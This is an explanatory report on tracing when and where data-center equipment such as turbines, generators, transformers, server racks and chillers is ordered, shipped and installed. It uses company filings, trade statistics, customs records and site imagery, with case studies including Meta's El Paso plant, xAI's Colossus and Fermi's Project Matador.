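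"Booked" is a much stronger word because it means the order is firm. Power Online's *Dynamis Power Solutions Awards Baker Hughes Major Power Generation Order* reports that Baker Hughes booked 76 turbines for Dynamis in the second quarter of 2026 and the matching gearboxes and generators in the third. The turbines total about 1.3 GW, or 17 MW each. Counting each quarter's bookings as separate power plants would count the same 1.3 GW twice. Dynamis builds the turbines into mobile units for both data centers and oil fields, so the booking doesn't show where they will go.

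The word "delivery" needs the most care, because the sales contract defines where delivery happens. If the maker only has to hand over the machine at the factory gate or load it onto a ship, it can truthfully report a delivery while the machine is still overseas. Reported revenue doesn't show that a machine has reached the site either, because makers of large custom machines often record revenue gradually as they build.

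The power figure in a headline may also be larger than the announcing company's own part of the project. In August 2026, Energy Vault announced an agreement to deploy 1.25 GW of power infrastructure for AI data centers, but it is supplying the batteries, power converters and control software, while the generators are Caterpillar's. Baker Hughes (2026) announced that Boom Supersonic, an aircraft developer that has promised Crusoe 1.21 GW of gas turbines, had ordered 25 generators. At 42 MW per turbine, Boom needs 29 generators, so this order covers only about 1.05 GW. The turbine seller, the generator maker and the data-center developer may each announce the same megawatts.

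### Where dated commitments appear

US-listed companies report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose free EDGAR website offers full-text search. A company that signs a material contract outside its ordinary business must normally file a Form 8-K within four business days. Selling turbines is a turbine maker's ordinary business, so many orders appear only in press releases and quarterly reports. Searching the buyer's filings as well as the maker's helps, because an order that is routine for the maker may be material for a small developer.

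A maker's order book, or backlog, is the value of the work it has sold but not yet recorded as revenue. If the maker also forecasts when the backlog will become revenue, readers can work out a rough delivery schedule. ERock, a Houston company that builds gas generators for data centers, had a backlog of $1.7 billion in mid-2026. Quartr's *ERock (EROC) Q2 2026 earnings summary* reports that the company expected $360–390 million of it to become revenue in 2026 and most of the total by the end of 2027. Most of the total means at least $850 million, so at least $460 million would become revenue in 2027. Readers can't tell from the total which customers will get their equipment first. Server makers in Taiwan also publish their sales every month.

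Companies that rent out generators often give more precise dates, because investors want to know when the rent starts. In September 2026, Kodiak Gas Services (2026) announced a six-year agreement to supply a West Texas data center with 76 MW from about 40 gas-engine generators. Kodiak expected to deploy them from the fourth quarter of 2026 into the first quarter of 2027, when revenue would also start. It did not name the customer, but described it as an operator with a hyperscaler contract and a lease guaranteed by a chip designer. Few leases have such a guarantor, so the operator's filings might identify the site.

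South Korean transformer makers listed on the main board of the Korea Exchange must report each supply contract worth at least 5% of their annual revenue, or 2.5% for the largest companies. The notices are free on DART, the website of the country's financial regulator. A notice normally includes a short description of the goods, the contract's value, the buyer, the sales region and the start and end dates. The end date is usually the best available guide to the last delivery. The maker can withhold the buyer's name for a period stated in the notice, so the notice is worth checking again when that period ends.

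These notices miss many data-center orders. HD Hyundai Electric's annual revenue is about 4 trillion won, so its disclosure threshold is around 100 billion won, or roughly $70 million. A large power transformer usually costs several million dollars, so an order of two or three for a 100 MW block would be well below that. Notices also rarely include the number of units or their MVA rating, so anyone tracking deliveries would have to guess these from the price.

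### The generators beside Meta's El Paso data center

Utility filings can include details that stock-exchange notices omit. Argus Media's *Meta funds El Paso nat gas plant as interim power fix* (2026) draws on a filing that the local utility, El Paso Electric, made with the Public Utility Commission of Texas. EnergyCapital's *ERock scores Anthropic deal, sees order backlog soar to $1.7B* adds the supplier's name and the plant's cost.

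| Item | What the filing and related reports give | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | El Paso Electric, with Meta paying for the plant | Whether a contractor or subsidiary appears on delivery papers |
| Supplier | ERock | Who makes the engines inside the generators |
| Quantity | 813 modular gas generators | How many are spares |
| Rating | 366 MW in total, or about 450 kW each | Output on a hot day |
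| Place | McCloud Generation, next to the data center | Nothing important |
| Delivery window | After construction began in 2026; the plant is to start in 2027 | The dates of individual deliveries |

A tracker should calculate the delivery window rather than copy the start date. The plant needs nearly all 813 generators in place to run at full output in 2027, so deliveries probably began in 2026 and will continue well into 2027.

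El Paso Electric's filing is better evidence of the plant's size than a press release. The utility wants the commission's approval, so it has a reason to present the plant favorably, but the commission's staff and the utility's customers can challenge its figures, and it would gain little by inflating the number of generators. The start date is only a forecast in both documents.

### Why buyers order before they have a site

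The Wood Mackenzie survey put the average wait at 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the step-up transformers that connect power plants to the grid. With a 128-week wait, a developer that wants grid power at the end of 2027 would have had to order its main transformer by July 2025, or earlier to allow time for transport and installation.

Heavy-duty turbines can take longer. In December 2025, GE Vernova told investors it expected to end the year with about 80 GW of gas turbines on order or under slot reservation. It planned to raise production to about 20 GW a year by mid-2026, and at that rate the queue would take about four years to clear. Its quarterly reports update both figures. Firm orders are the better guide to future deliveries because customers can give up reserved slots more easily.

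A developer can often find land and a customer in less time than equipment takes to arrive, so it may make sense to commit to equipment first, as Chevron did. In January 2025, Chevron, the investment firm Engine No. 1 and GE Vernova announced a plan for up to 4 GW of gas power for data centers, using seven of GE Vernova's large 7HA turbines. They named no site or customer. News reports linked Microsoft to the resulting West Texas project only in 2026, more than a year later. Chevron's early commitment was a slot reservation, which carried less risk than a firm order for seven turbines.

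Waiting lists also attract speculators. James Burke, chief executive of the power producer Vistra, said that queues for grid connections "were overstated across the country and especially in ERCOT," the main Texas grid, and blamed speculation by developers, according to Howland (2026), in *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*. His statement is more credible because power producers normally benefit when investors expect high demand, although it also makes Vistra's own projects look better by comparison. Developers have the same incentive to speculate on factory slots. A developer may reserve turbines for three possible sites and build only one, or sell its slot to someone else.

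Buyers wait much less time for a machine that has already been built. The table compares four announcements, including the Ansaldo and New Fortress deals discussed below. The fourth, a supply agreement between Titus Low Carbon Ventures (2025) and AB Energy USA, covers 673 MW of gas engines for data-center power parks in Texas.

| Deal | Announced | First date promised | Time between | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
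| Titus and AB Energy | September 2025 | 400 MW in operation by the fourth quarter of 2027 | Up to 27 months | New |
| Ansaldo and Pacifico | July 2026 | First deliveries in 2027 | 5 to 17 months | New |
| Kodiak and a West Texas data center | September 2026 | First units in the fourth quarter of 2026 | Up to 3 months | From its existing fleet |
| New Fortress and an unnamed company | November 2026 | First units in the fourth quarter of 2026 | Up to 2 months | Already owned |

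These intervals can be shorter than the full lead times, because a buyer may have reserved a slot long before the announcement, but they still help rule out false matches. For example, AB Energy USA imported 243 tons of gas-engine generators in September 2025, the month of the Titus announcement. Those generators must have left the factory at about the time of the announcement or earlier, so they were more likely for another customer, unless Titus had placed its order well before the announcement.

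### Ansaldo's eight turbines

Three announcements from 2026 show how far the published details can take a tracker.

| | Ansaldo | ERock | New Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer or user | Pacifico Energy | Probably a venture of Vistra and two partners | An unnamed investment-grade company |
| Quantity | Eight turbines and generators | Roughly 1,080 generators, by calculation | Ten mobile turbines |
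| Power | About 640 MW, from the model's usual rating | 486 MW for the campus | Up to 300 MW |
| Place | Texas | Texas, very probably Bryant Ranch | United States |
| Timing | First deliveries in 2027 | Campus power from the fourth quarter of 2027 | Deliveries from late 2026 to early 2027 |
| Stage | Signed supply contract | Agreement on delivery and installation | Signed lease |

Teleborsa's *Ansaldo Energia torna nel mercato USA* reported Ansaldo's contract in July 2026. According to the American Public Power Association, Ansaldo will supply Pacifico with eight AE64.3A turbines and their generators for a data-center power project in Texas. The announcement is unusually complete in giving the maker, buyer, model and quantity, but it leaves out the rating. The AE64.3A normally produces about 80 MW, so eight would have a nameplate capacity of about 640 MW.

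The main missing detail is the site. *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects* (Baddour, 2026) includes a picture of Pacifico's GW Ranch Energy Center, an obvious candidate. But a developer can have several projects in one state, so the picture isn't enough to assign the turbines to GW Ranch. The site's air permit would be a good test, because Texas permits often list the turbine models. An application listing eight AE64.3A units would be a strong match.

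The timing is also vague, since "first deliveries" could mean one turbine in December 2027 and the others in 2028 or later. Neither company has publicly traded shares, so there will be no quarterly reports to check for a fuller schedule. But the turbines will probably come from Genoa by ship, so from early 2027 a tracker can search sea import records for Ansaldo and for heavy single pieces landing in Texas.

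Ansaldo has a motive to make the project sound important, as it does with the word "strategic." The order is its first for a new US power plant in more than 30 years, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *Ansaldo returns to the US market with a contract for eight turbines* quotes the company as hoping for more work with Pacifico. But these are not reasons to invent a contract that its named customer could deny, so the order's existence is much better supported than the data center's timetable.

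JPT's *Gas Turbine Order Furthers Baker Hughes’ Attention on Data Centers* reports a similar order from the power developer Twenty20 Energy for ten turbines, supporting up to 250 MW, for data-center projects in Georgia and Texas. First deliveries are due in 2027. The reported details name the states but not how many turbines each will get, so a tracker can't yet assign a number to either one.

### ERock's generators and the 486 MW campus

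*ERock Will Supply Generators for 486-MW Texas Data Center Campus* (Proctor, 2026) reported on December 3, 2026, an agreement to "support delivery and installation" of ERock's generators. That wording is weaker than "purchase order" because it could describe either a new sale or a contract to install machines that someone had already bought.

A day earlier, Vistra (2026) had announced a power agreement with the oil producer Diamondback Energy and Helix Digital Infrastructure for a data-center campus in West Texas. EconoTimes' *Vistra, Diamondback and Helix Target 486 MW for West Texas AI Campus* (2026) places the campus at Bryant Ranch, near Midland, and reports that it will serve an unnamed "leading frontier AI lab." ERock's generators are very likely for this campus, because the capacity and state match and the announcements came a day apart.

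If the generators are the same model as the El Paso units, 486 MW would require about 1,080 of them. ERock assembles its generators in Houston, so finished machines shipped to Midland would not appear in import records.

These generators could be counted twice. In August, ERock reported an order from Anthropic for 470 MW of equipment, and that order and the December agreement could easily involve the same machines. According to Quartr, ERock's production was already sold out through 2027 and into 2028, so it would be hard to add another 486 MW for a campus that is to start in late 2027. More likely, the December agreement assigns a destination to generators already in the backlog. Anthropic's order is the best candidate because it is close to 486 MW and Anthropic is a frontier AI lab.

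This is still an inference. ERock might have expanded its production or lost another customer, and the 16 MW difference has no public explanation. Until a filing settles the question, a careful total would count the two deals as about 486 MW, with a possible maximum of 956 MW.

ERock's next quarterly report should help show whether the generators are a new order. The 366 MW El Paso plant costs $473 million, or about $1.3 million per megawatt, so a new 486 MW plant would cost about $630 million at the same rate. Some of that would go to other companies, but a wholly new order should still add several hundred million dollars to ERock's backlog. If the backlog hardly changes, the generators were probably in it already.

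The campus documents contain firmer commitments on electricity than on equipment. Focal News' *Vistra, Diamondback and KKR's Helix Plan $2.3B Gas-Fired AI Data Center Campus* (2026) quotes Burke as saying that "definitive agreements" are in place. These include a 15-year power purchase agreement, which requires Vistra to supply power but may let it change the machines that produce it. The article also gives the generating capacity as "up to" 486 MW, so fewer generators could arrive than that figure implies.

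The campus may add a grid connection of up to 800 MW in 2029 at the earliest. If the partners had ordered a large transformer on the day of the announcement, it would arrive in mid-May 2029 with an average wait. The 2029 date is possible, but the partners would probably miss it if they still had no transformer on order by the end of 2027.

Both companies gain from optimism about the project. ERock's shares rose nearly 23% after it announced the Anthropic order, two months after its stock-market debut, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in ERock's newsroom. Vistra has committed up to $1 billion to Helix's fund, according to EconoTimes, so it has a stake as an investor as well as a power seller. These interests give little reason to doubt the signed agreements, but both companies benefit from naming an early start date, and a delay might not become public for a year.

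### New Fortress's ten mobile turbines

New Fortress Energy, a gas and power company, has agreed to lease ten mobile turbines to a US company for at least five years. Offshore Engineer's *New Fortress Energy Strikes US Power Deal, Keeps FLNG Restart Target* (2026) reports a combined output of up to 300 MW, or 30 MW per turbine. Deliveries were to begin in the fourth quarter of 2026 and finish in the first quarter of 2027.

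Of the three, this one gives the most precise delivery window but the least information about the destination. The lessee and the site are secret, and New Fortress referred only to "growing demand for power in the USA," without mentioning a data center. The short notice, the mobile turbines and the five-year term would all suit a data center waiting for a grid connection, but also a utility short of power or a large factory.

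New Fortress's chief executive, Wes Edens, said the lease would put the turbines into use faster than the alternatives and bring in significant cash. The company also stressed that its customer was investment grade, which matters mainly to lenders and shareholders. New Fortress therefore has a motive to make the income sound secure, but little reason to invent early delivery dates, because its accounts for the first half of 2027 should show whether the rent has started.

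A tracker could look for the site by searching air permits and applications for ten turbines of about 30 MW each, starting with data centers that have buildings but no grid power. New Fortress has run power projects in Latin America and the Caribbean. If the leased turbines are coming from there, they will probably arrive by ship, and the bills of lading may list a New Fortress subsidiary as the shipper. If the turbines are already in the United States, they can move on ordinary or oversize truck permits, and the first may have reached the site before anyone outside the two companies knows the site's location.

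## Tracing server racks and cooling units

Server racks and chillers are harder to trace than transformers or turbines, even though racks are the most valuable equipment a data center receives and dozens of chillers stand outside it. Racks travel on ordinary trucks and cargo planes, and customs doesn't publish the manifests for either. Many factories build racks and chillers, so watching any one of them wouldn't catch every shipment. Finished racks may also wait in an assembler's warehouse until the data hall has power and cooling, so they can cross the border weeks before they reach the site.

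Server racks are valuable, but that doesn't make them any more visible. Trucks crossing the border around El Paso carried goods worth $108,370 on average in early 2026, according to the Hunt Institute (2026), a research center at the University of Texas at El Paso. Server racks from the Mexican border city of Ciudad Juárez can weigh more than two metric tons each, according to *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* (2026), so a truck might carry ten. At the $3.7 million per rack implied by Epoch AI's cost figure, that load would be worth $37 million, about 340 times the average. A Mexican state official quoted in the same article says one truck of servers is worth as much as a thousand cars, which is close to this estimate.

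### From a Taiwanese chip to the data hall

*Tariff Armageddon?* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) describes the early steps in making Nvidia's racks. The chipmaker TSMC sends finished chip packages to Foxconn or Wistron, which mount them on circuit boards in Taiwan or Mexico. The two firms sell the boards back to Nvidia, which sells them to the companies that assemble servers and racks.

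| Step | Place | HS code if it crosses a border | Public trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Taiwan | 8542.31 | TSMC's monthly sales |
| Circuit board | Taiwan or Mexico | 8473.30 or 8471.80 | Board makers' monthly sales, national trade totals |
| Compute tray, the server that slides into a rack | Often Taiwan | 8471.50 | National trade totals |
| Finished rack | Mexico, Taiwan or the United States | 8471.50 | Trade totals by country and crossing, customs rulings |
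| Trip to the site | By truck, or by air and then truck | None of its own | Usually nothing |
| Installation | The data hall | None | Statements by the operator or a supplier |

Customs rulings are an overlooked source of information about the middle of this route. An importer can ask customs in advance how it will treat a product, and customs publishes the answer. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) concerns a GB300 NVL72 rack imported by the Texas subsidiary of Pegatron, a Taiwanese assembler. Workers in Mexico put 18 Taiwanese compute trays into a rack, add cooling pipes, coolant, a power module and a network switch, then connect the cables and test the rack. The ruling includes the importer, model and route, but not the quantity or customer.

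Kelly, in *Taiwan firms key to nearshoring and reshoring to support AI boom*, places the factories of Inventec, Pegatron and Wiwynn in Ciudad Juárez, Quanta's in Monterrey, and Foxconn's in both Chihuahua state and Guadalajara. Foxconn, Inventec, Wistron and Pegatron also announced server plants in Texas in 2025. A finished rack from one of the Texas plants would not cross a border, though its trays probably would.

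Racks with chips from companies other than Nvidia follow similar routes. In 2025, according to Patel and colleagues, Accton made the boards for Amazon's Trainium 2 chips in Taiwan and Wiwynn assembled the racks in Mexico, while Google used Celestica. A search limited to Nvidia's suppliers would miss some of these racks.

Some parts leave a shipping record on the way to Mexico. A container unloaded at Los Angeles or Long Beach can reach a factory on the Mexican border in less than two days. Its bill of lading should appear in US sea import records even though the parts are only in transit. A tracker can search for the assemblers' Mexican subsidiaries as consignees, but the results will show only that a factory is busy, not which customer it is supplying.

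### What monthly trade statistics measure

Most finished servers fall under HS code 8471.50. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026) combines this code with 8471.80, which includes some Nvidia server boards, and 8473.30, which covers computer parts. The three codes include some goods unrelated to AI, but using fewer can mislead because countries classify the same goods differently. In July 2025, the United States and Taiwan each reported about $13 billion of trade with the other under these codes. The United States put most of it under 8471.50, while Taiwan reported more under each of the other two.

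News reports often use the whole heading 8471, which also includes laptops and disk drives. The 2025 figures below, from Opportimes (2026), appear to use that heading.

| Origin of US computer imports | 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | $89.9 billion | 36% |
| Taiwan | $85.5 billion | 34% |
| Vietnam | $33.8 billion | 13% |
| Thailand | $20.8 billion | 8% |
| All others | $21.0 billion | 8% |
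| Total | $251.0 billion | 100% |

Mexico sold the United States $90.8 billion of computer equipment from January to July 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to El Economista's *México, primer exportador de equipo de cómputo a Estados Unidos* (2026). That was 36.8% of US computer equipment imports, which implies total imports of about $247 billion, 85% more than a year earlier. The article gives Mexico's 2025 share as 26.8%, but its growth rates imply about 35% for January to July of that year.

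Taiwan was still slightly ahead in servers alone in the first half of 2026. The bank Banamex puts its share of US server imports at 36% and Mexico's at 34.5%, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* (2026). Mexico overtook Taiwan in May and supplied nearly 40% in the second quarter. The shares are more useful here than the dollar figures. At those shares, Mexico's $60.4 billion would imply total US server imports of $175 billion and Taiwan's $72.2 billion would imply $201 billion, so the figures can't all cover the same goods.

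The split between Mexico and Taiwan also depends on how customs defines origin. In the Pegatron ruling, the rack qualifies for duty-free treatment under the North American trade agreement, but customs considers it Taiwanese when applying certain extra tariffs, because the trays do the computing. Import statistics could therefore credit such a rack to either country. At Laredo, Texas, importers seem to declare nearly all such racks as Mexican. Laredo EDC (2026), the city's economic development corporation, reports $8.34 billion in computer imports there in September 2026, but only $142 million in imports of all goods from Taiwan.

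These statistics are good evidence of the national pace because they come out every month, cover every mode of transport and don't depend on whether an importer has hidden its name. They also show that growth continued into the autumn, with US goods imports reaching a record $365 billion in October. *Trump, the trade deficit and AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) links that record to the AI build-out.

An 85% rise in value doesn't mean 85% more racks, because each generation of racks costs more than the last. Weight helps separate price from quantity. The Census Bureau's free database, USA Trade Online, gives the value and weight of air cargo by airport and product. A GB200 rack costs $3.7 million and weighs 1.4 metric tons, so it is worth about $2,600 per kilogram, several times as much as an ordinary server. If the average value per kilogram rises sharply at one airport, AI racks are a likely reason.

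Trade statistics can't identify a site. If the $2.6 billion of servers for a 100 MW block arrive over three months, they add less than $0.9 billion a month to imports that averaged about $35 billion a month in early 2026. Ordinary monthly variation could easily hide an increase of roughly 2.5%. The Census Bureau also publishes imports by state of destination, and a sudden rise in a small state with one large project would be a useful clue. But the declared destination may be a warehouse, and in Texas dozens of projects could explain the same rise.

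### Which border crossing

Figures for individual crossings reveal more about the factories than about the data centers. The growth at Laredo has been extraordinary.

| Crossing | Period | Computer imports |
|---|---|---|
| Laredo | 2023 | $6.1 billion |
| Laredo | 2024 | $13.4 billion |
| Laredo | 2025 | $30.8 billion |
| Laredo | September 2026 alone | $8.3 billion |
| El Paso | 2024 | $16.6 billion |

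The 2024 figures come from Maldonado, Chen and González (2025), and the 2023 and 2025 figures come from Texas Border Business' *Port Laredo Slips to Third*. Laredo is the natural crossing for factories in Monterrey and Guadalajara, while El Paso is across the river from Ciudad Juárez.

El Paso's computer imports don't include all of Ciudad Juárez's output. Kelly reports that Mexico's computer exports more than doubled to over $85 billion in 2025, so the 2024 total was roughly $40 billion. Kelly also reports that Chihuahua state accounted for almost two-thirds of the 2024 total. That is about $27 billion, or $10 billion more than El Paso's computer imports. Much of the difference probably crossed at Santa Teresa, New Mexico, just west of El Paso, where Foxconn has a large plant on the Mexican side.

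Watching the bridges at Laredo would not be a practical way to trace server racks, because too few of the trucks would be carrying them. If the $8.34 billion of computers that passed through Laredo in September had all been AI racks, ten to a truck, they would have filled about 225 trucks. Laredo EDC reports about 14,000 trucks a day on the two commercial bridges, or 420,000 a month. Many of the computers were cheaper than AI racks, so they filled more trucks, but even ten times as many would be only about one truck in 190.

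Official freight statistics can mislead anyone tracking servers. *North American Transborder Freight increased 19.9% in June 2026 from June 2025* (Bureau of Transportation Statistics, 2026) lists "Computer-Related Machinery and Parts" as the top commodity, at $34.5 billion. The bureau uses this label for all of HS chapter 84, which also includes engines, gas turbines and chillers. The figure combines imports and exports, and covers trade with both Canada and Mexico.

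### Counting the same rack twice

Suppose a Taiwanese factory sends 18 trays worth $3.3 million to Ciudad Juárez, and the assembler there sends a finished $3.7 million rack to Texas. Taiwan records $3.3 million in exports and Mexico records $3.7 million. Adding them counts the trays twice and gives $7 million for a single $3.7 million rack. Analysts can't detect the double count from the HS code, because customs puts both the trays and the rack under 8471.50.

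Mexico exported $82.9 billion of servers in the first half of 2026 and imported $28.4 billion of servers from Taiwan, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Mexico's Server Boom Reshapes AI Data Center Supply Chains* (2026). Adding Taiwan's worldwide server exports to Mexico's would double-count a little less than that $28.4 billion, because some server trays were probably still in Mexican factories at the end of June.

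Subtracting the $28.4 billion from Mexico's exports leaves $54.5 billion, which still includes components imported under other codes and from other countries, so it is not the value added in Mexico. Mexico imported $43.9 billion of goods of all kinds from Taiwan in the same six months, and the bank UBS estimates that Mexican electronics factories import more than 95% of their inputs, according to Mexico News Daily's *How Taiwanese imports are fueling Mexico’s record tech exports* (2026).

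The simplest way to reduce double counting is to use only US imports, where a finished rack appears once, when it enters the country. Some components may still be counted twice. Maldonado and colleagues report that El Paso exported $4.0 billion of office-machine components and $3.6 billion of semiconductors in 2024. If some of these first reached the United States from Asia, they were counted as US imports on arrival and again as part of a server imported from Mexico.

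Mexico's tray imports can also give early notice of rack exports, because the trays arrive before the racks leave. The $28.4 billion imported was already nearly double the $15.1 billion for all of 2025, so rack exports were likely to keep growing in the second half of 2026.

### The assemblers' monthly sales

Companies listed in Taiwan must publish each month's revenue by the tenth of the following month. The rule covers Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn, Inventec and Pegatron, and their figures appear weeks before detailed US import data. A sharp rise in revenue at several of them is good evidence that rack production is growing.

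Adding these revenue figures together can count some sales twice. Wiwynn is a subsidiary of Wistron, whose consolidated revenue already includes Wiwynn's. And when Wistron sells a board to Nvidia and Quanta later sells a rack containing it, both companies' sales can include the board's value. Quanta's sales may exclude that value if the customer buys the chips itself and pays Quanta only for its work. A change in that arrangement can raise or lower revenue even if the number of racks stays the same.

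Manufacturers' monthly sales are little help in tracing racks to one site. Foxconn's revenue in October 2025 was nearly NT$900 billion, or about $29 billion. Building all the racks for a 100 MW block over three months would add about 3% to its revenue in a month like that, less than the usual swing in iPhone sales. The same order would be much more noticeable at Wiwynn, which is smaller and makes mainly servers, but the monthly figures still wouldn't identify the customer.

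### Servers followed by customs records and tracking devices

The best-known cases of tracing individual server shipments concern export controls rather than construction. In October 2024, Bloomberg used Indian customs data from commercial trade databases to trace Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers, which each hold eight AI chips. It found that Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian pharmaceutical company, had exported 1,111 of them to Russia between April and August 2024, for about $300 million.

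The price, about $270,000 per server, supports the identification. It is plausible for a server with eight of Nvidia's leading chips at the time, but far too high for an ordinary one. The method depended on India's detailed customs records, so it would not work for a rack trucked from Ciudad Juárez to Texas. The Indian records also listed Russian trading companies as the buyers, so they didn't show where the servers were installed.

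Reuters reported in August 2025 that US officials had secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments they considered at high risk of diversion to China. The shipments included Dell and Supermicro servers with Nvidia and AMD chips. In one 2024 case, officials put large trackers on the shipping boxes and hid smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers.

The aim was to build cases against people who broke export rules. Reuters relied mainly on unnamed sources and didn't report how many trackers there were or where they ended up, so the success rate is unknown. Smugglers knew about the method. In a US criminal case, one suspect had told another to check servers carefully for trackers. A tracker hidden in the packaging may also be thrown away at a warehouse before the server is shipped onward. Outside researchers have no lawful access to the crates, so they can't copy this method.

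### Chillers and cooling towers

Cooling units are large enough to see but too common to trace by type. Many are made in the United States. Trane builds chillers there, as do Carrier in North Carolina, Daikin Applied in Virginia, and Modine, whose Airedale brand specializes in data centers, in Mississippi. Cooling towers are also mostly made in the country. SPX builds its Marley towers in Kansas, and Evapco has its headquarters and a large factory in Maryland.

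Imported chillers come mainly by truck from Mexico and by sea from Europe, where many of the factories are in northern Italy and France. A search for "chiller" in import records is therefore most likely to find the European units. National statistics mix data-center chillers with other machines. Air-conditioning machines were the seventh-largest import at Laredo in September 2025, but that category includes units for homes and offices.

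A site may rent its first chillers instead of buying them. Elon Musk said in February 2025 that xAI had rented about a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States for its Memphis data center. Rented units arrive on trailers from depots around the country, and a search of customs records or manufacturers' orders would miss them.

Counting the cooling units on site is the best substitute for freight records. Permanent chillers stand on roofs or in rows beside the building, and repeated satellite or drone images show when new ones appear. If an image from March 3 shows 20 chillers and one from March 31 shows 56, crews installed 36 in four weeks, or nine a week. If the building's permit lists 74, crews working at that rate would install the remaining 18 in about two weeks, by mid-April.

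The image dates limit how precisely the deliveries can be dated. All 36 units could have arrived on March 4 or on March 30. Some may also have spent weeks in a nearby storage yard, so the tracker should search the whole property for long boxes with rows of fans. Counting fans can help when the edges of the units are blurred. Each chiller at Stargate Abilene has 24 fans, so 240 fans would mean ten chillers.

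The chiller count also gives an upper limit on the load the racks can run. With 56 of 74 chillers in place, the building could support at most about three-quarters of its planned load, or slightly more if the 74 include spares. The method doesn't work for coolant distribution units, the pumps and heat exchangers that serve the racks, because they are usually indoors.

### Dating the first racks in Memphis and Abilene

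Racks are easiest to date when a company announces that it has installed them, but such announcements can describe the equipment in detail without giving its location. In October 2025, Microsoft announced that it had a working cluster of more than 4,600 GB300 chips for OpenAI. At 72 chips per rack, that is probably 64 racks, or 4,608 chips. Microsoft didn't name the data center, so the announcement couldn't be matched to a building.

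For Colossus in Memphis, several public statements from 2024 make it possible to date the first rack to within a few days.

| Date in 2024 | Evidence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About May 2 | Musk's later statement that the project took 122 days, counted back from September 1 | Work began |
| June 5 | Announcement by the Greater Memphis Chamber | The site became public |
| June 19 | Musk's post that Dell was assembling half the racks and Supermicro the other half | Suppliers were building the racks |
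| About July 3 | Nvidia's later statement that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived | The first rack reached the data hall |
| July 22 | Musk's post that training had started | The first racks were running |
| About September 1 | Musk's post that the 100,000-chip cluster had come online that weekend | The first phase was complete |

The July 3 date for the first rack comes from counting back 19 days from July 22. Nvidia's October 2024 statement gives the 19-day interval but not the starting date. Counting back from the full cluster's completion around September 1 would put the first rack in mid-August, but Musk had already reported by then that training was under way, so July 22 is the more likely reference point.

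Musk's July post mentioned 100,000 chips, but his September post makes it unlikely that all of them were already running in July. The July post is better evidence of when training started than of how many racks had arrived.

The dates also imply a delivery rate. Supermicro's racks at Colossus held 64 chips each. If Dell's held the same number, the 100,000 chips, worth about $3 billion, needed about 1,560 racks. Installing them between July 3 and September 1 would mean delivering 26 racks a day, or about three ordinary truckloads. Three trucks a day would attract little attention in an industrial part of Memphis.

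xAI's racks arrived before the Chinese transformers that Oligarch Watch found in customs data. The first of those transformers landed in October 2024 or later. xAI could start early because it used mobile gas turbines while it waited for more grid power. A tracker who waited for the transformers before looking for racks would have been at least three months late.

The best evidence of rack deliveries at Stargate Abilene is a single sentence from OpenAI, which announced on July 22, 2025 that Oracle had begun delivering the first GB200 racks in June and that early training and other work had recently started. The announcement therefore came 22 to 51 days after the first delivery, which was about a year after construction began in June 2024.

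An earlier report supports the timing but leaves the number of racks unclear. In March 2025, Bloomberg reported a plan to install 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips at Abilene by summer. Each GB200 combines two AI chips with a conventional processor, and a rack holds 36 of these combined units. The plan could mean about 440 racks, or 220 if Bloomberg was counting individual AI chips. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how many had arrived.

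Because of Oracle's role, a search of delivery records for Crusoe and OpenAI, the names most closely linked to the site, could have missed every rack.

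## Checking that equipment reached the site and is in use

Even an accurate delivery record can mislead, because a turbine that landed in Houston may then spend a year in a storage yard, go to another buyer or stand unconnected beside an unfinished building. Anyone tracing a delivery therefore also needs to find out where the equipment went next and whether it is in use.

| What happened to the equipment | What a tracker may wrongly conclude | Where to check |
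|---|---|---|
| It is in storage at a port or yard | It is at the site | Road permits, dated photographs of the site |
| The owner resold it | The first buyer's site has it | The new owner's permits and announcements |
| A lender has a claim on it | The project is sure to keep it | Company filings, state registers of secured loans |
| The owner moved it to another site | Both sites have it | Serial numbers, images of both sites from similar dates |
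| It is for a utility or another customer | It is for the data center | Utility filings, local news |
| It is in place but idle | It is powering computers | Utility statements, thermal images |

American lenders normally register a claim on equipment by filing a public document, called a UCC financing statement, with a state office. The statement names the borrower and describes the equipment, sometimes by serial number.

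A utility's delivery is easy to mistake for a data center's. The Gilmer Mirror's *Massive Equipment Delivery Marks Major Milestone for SWEPCO’s New Hallsville Power Plant* (2026) is about a delivery to a 450 MW plant that the utility SWEPCO is building in East Texas. Three turbines for a data-center project near Amarillo arrived in Houston the same month, and anyone looking for them on Texas roads could have found SWEPCO's equipment instead.

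### The first six turbines for Project Matador

The Amarillo project is Fermi America's Project Matador, whose six SGT-800 turbines reached Houston on seven ships. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy and data-center projects, reports in its case file *Fermi America (Project Matador)* that Fermi raised about $746 million on the stock market in October 2025, before it had any revenue or a contracted tenant. Fermi told investors it expected to open its first million square feet by April 2026 and have 1 GW of generation by the end of that year.

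Fermi ordered the six turbines in September 2025, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Fermi America Receives First Gas Turbines*. Siemens Energy could hardly have built and shipped six new machines in five months, so it had probably started them for another customer. Cleanview lists the purchase as "via Firebird LNG," a name that suggests a liquefied natural gas project. A tracker who had matched the turbines to that project would have had to reassign them to Fermi.

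All the reports of the landing come from a single announcement on February 9, in which Fermi America (2026) said that the equipment had arrived at the Port of Houston, about 600 miles by road from Amarillo.

News outlets changed the wording as they rewrote the original account. Alliance News' *Fermi shares rise as Siemens Energy gas turbines arrive at project* put the turbines at Project Matador. Modern Power Systems wrote that Fermi had "taken delivery," which could mean at the project or where the turbines landed, and gave the turbine's rating as 45 to 57 GW instead of MW. At least five accounts described the landing, including those in Pipeline & Gas Journal and Industrial Info Resources, but they amount to one piece of evidence.

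That evidence is fairly good, because investors can sue a listed company over false statements and anyone could check import records for the shipments. But in February the evidence supported only the claim that six turbines were in Houston. Fermi had paused construction the week before because of permits, so it had little reason to hurry the turbines to the site.

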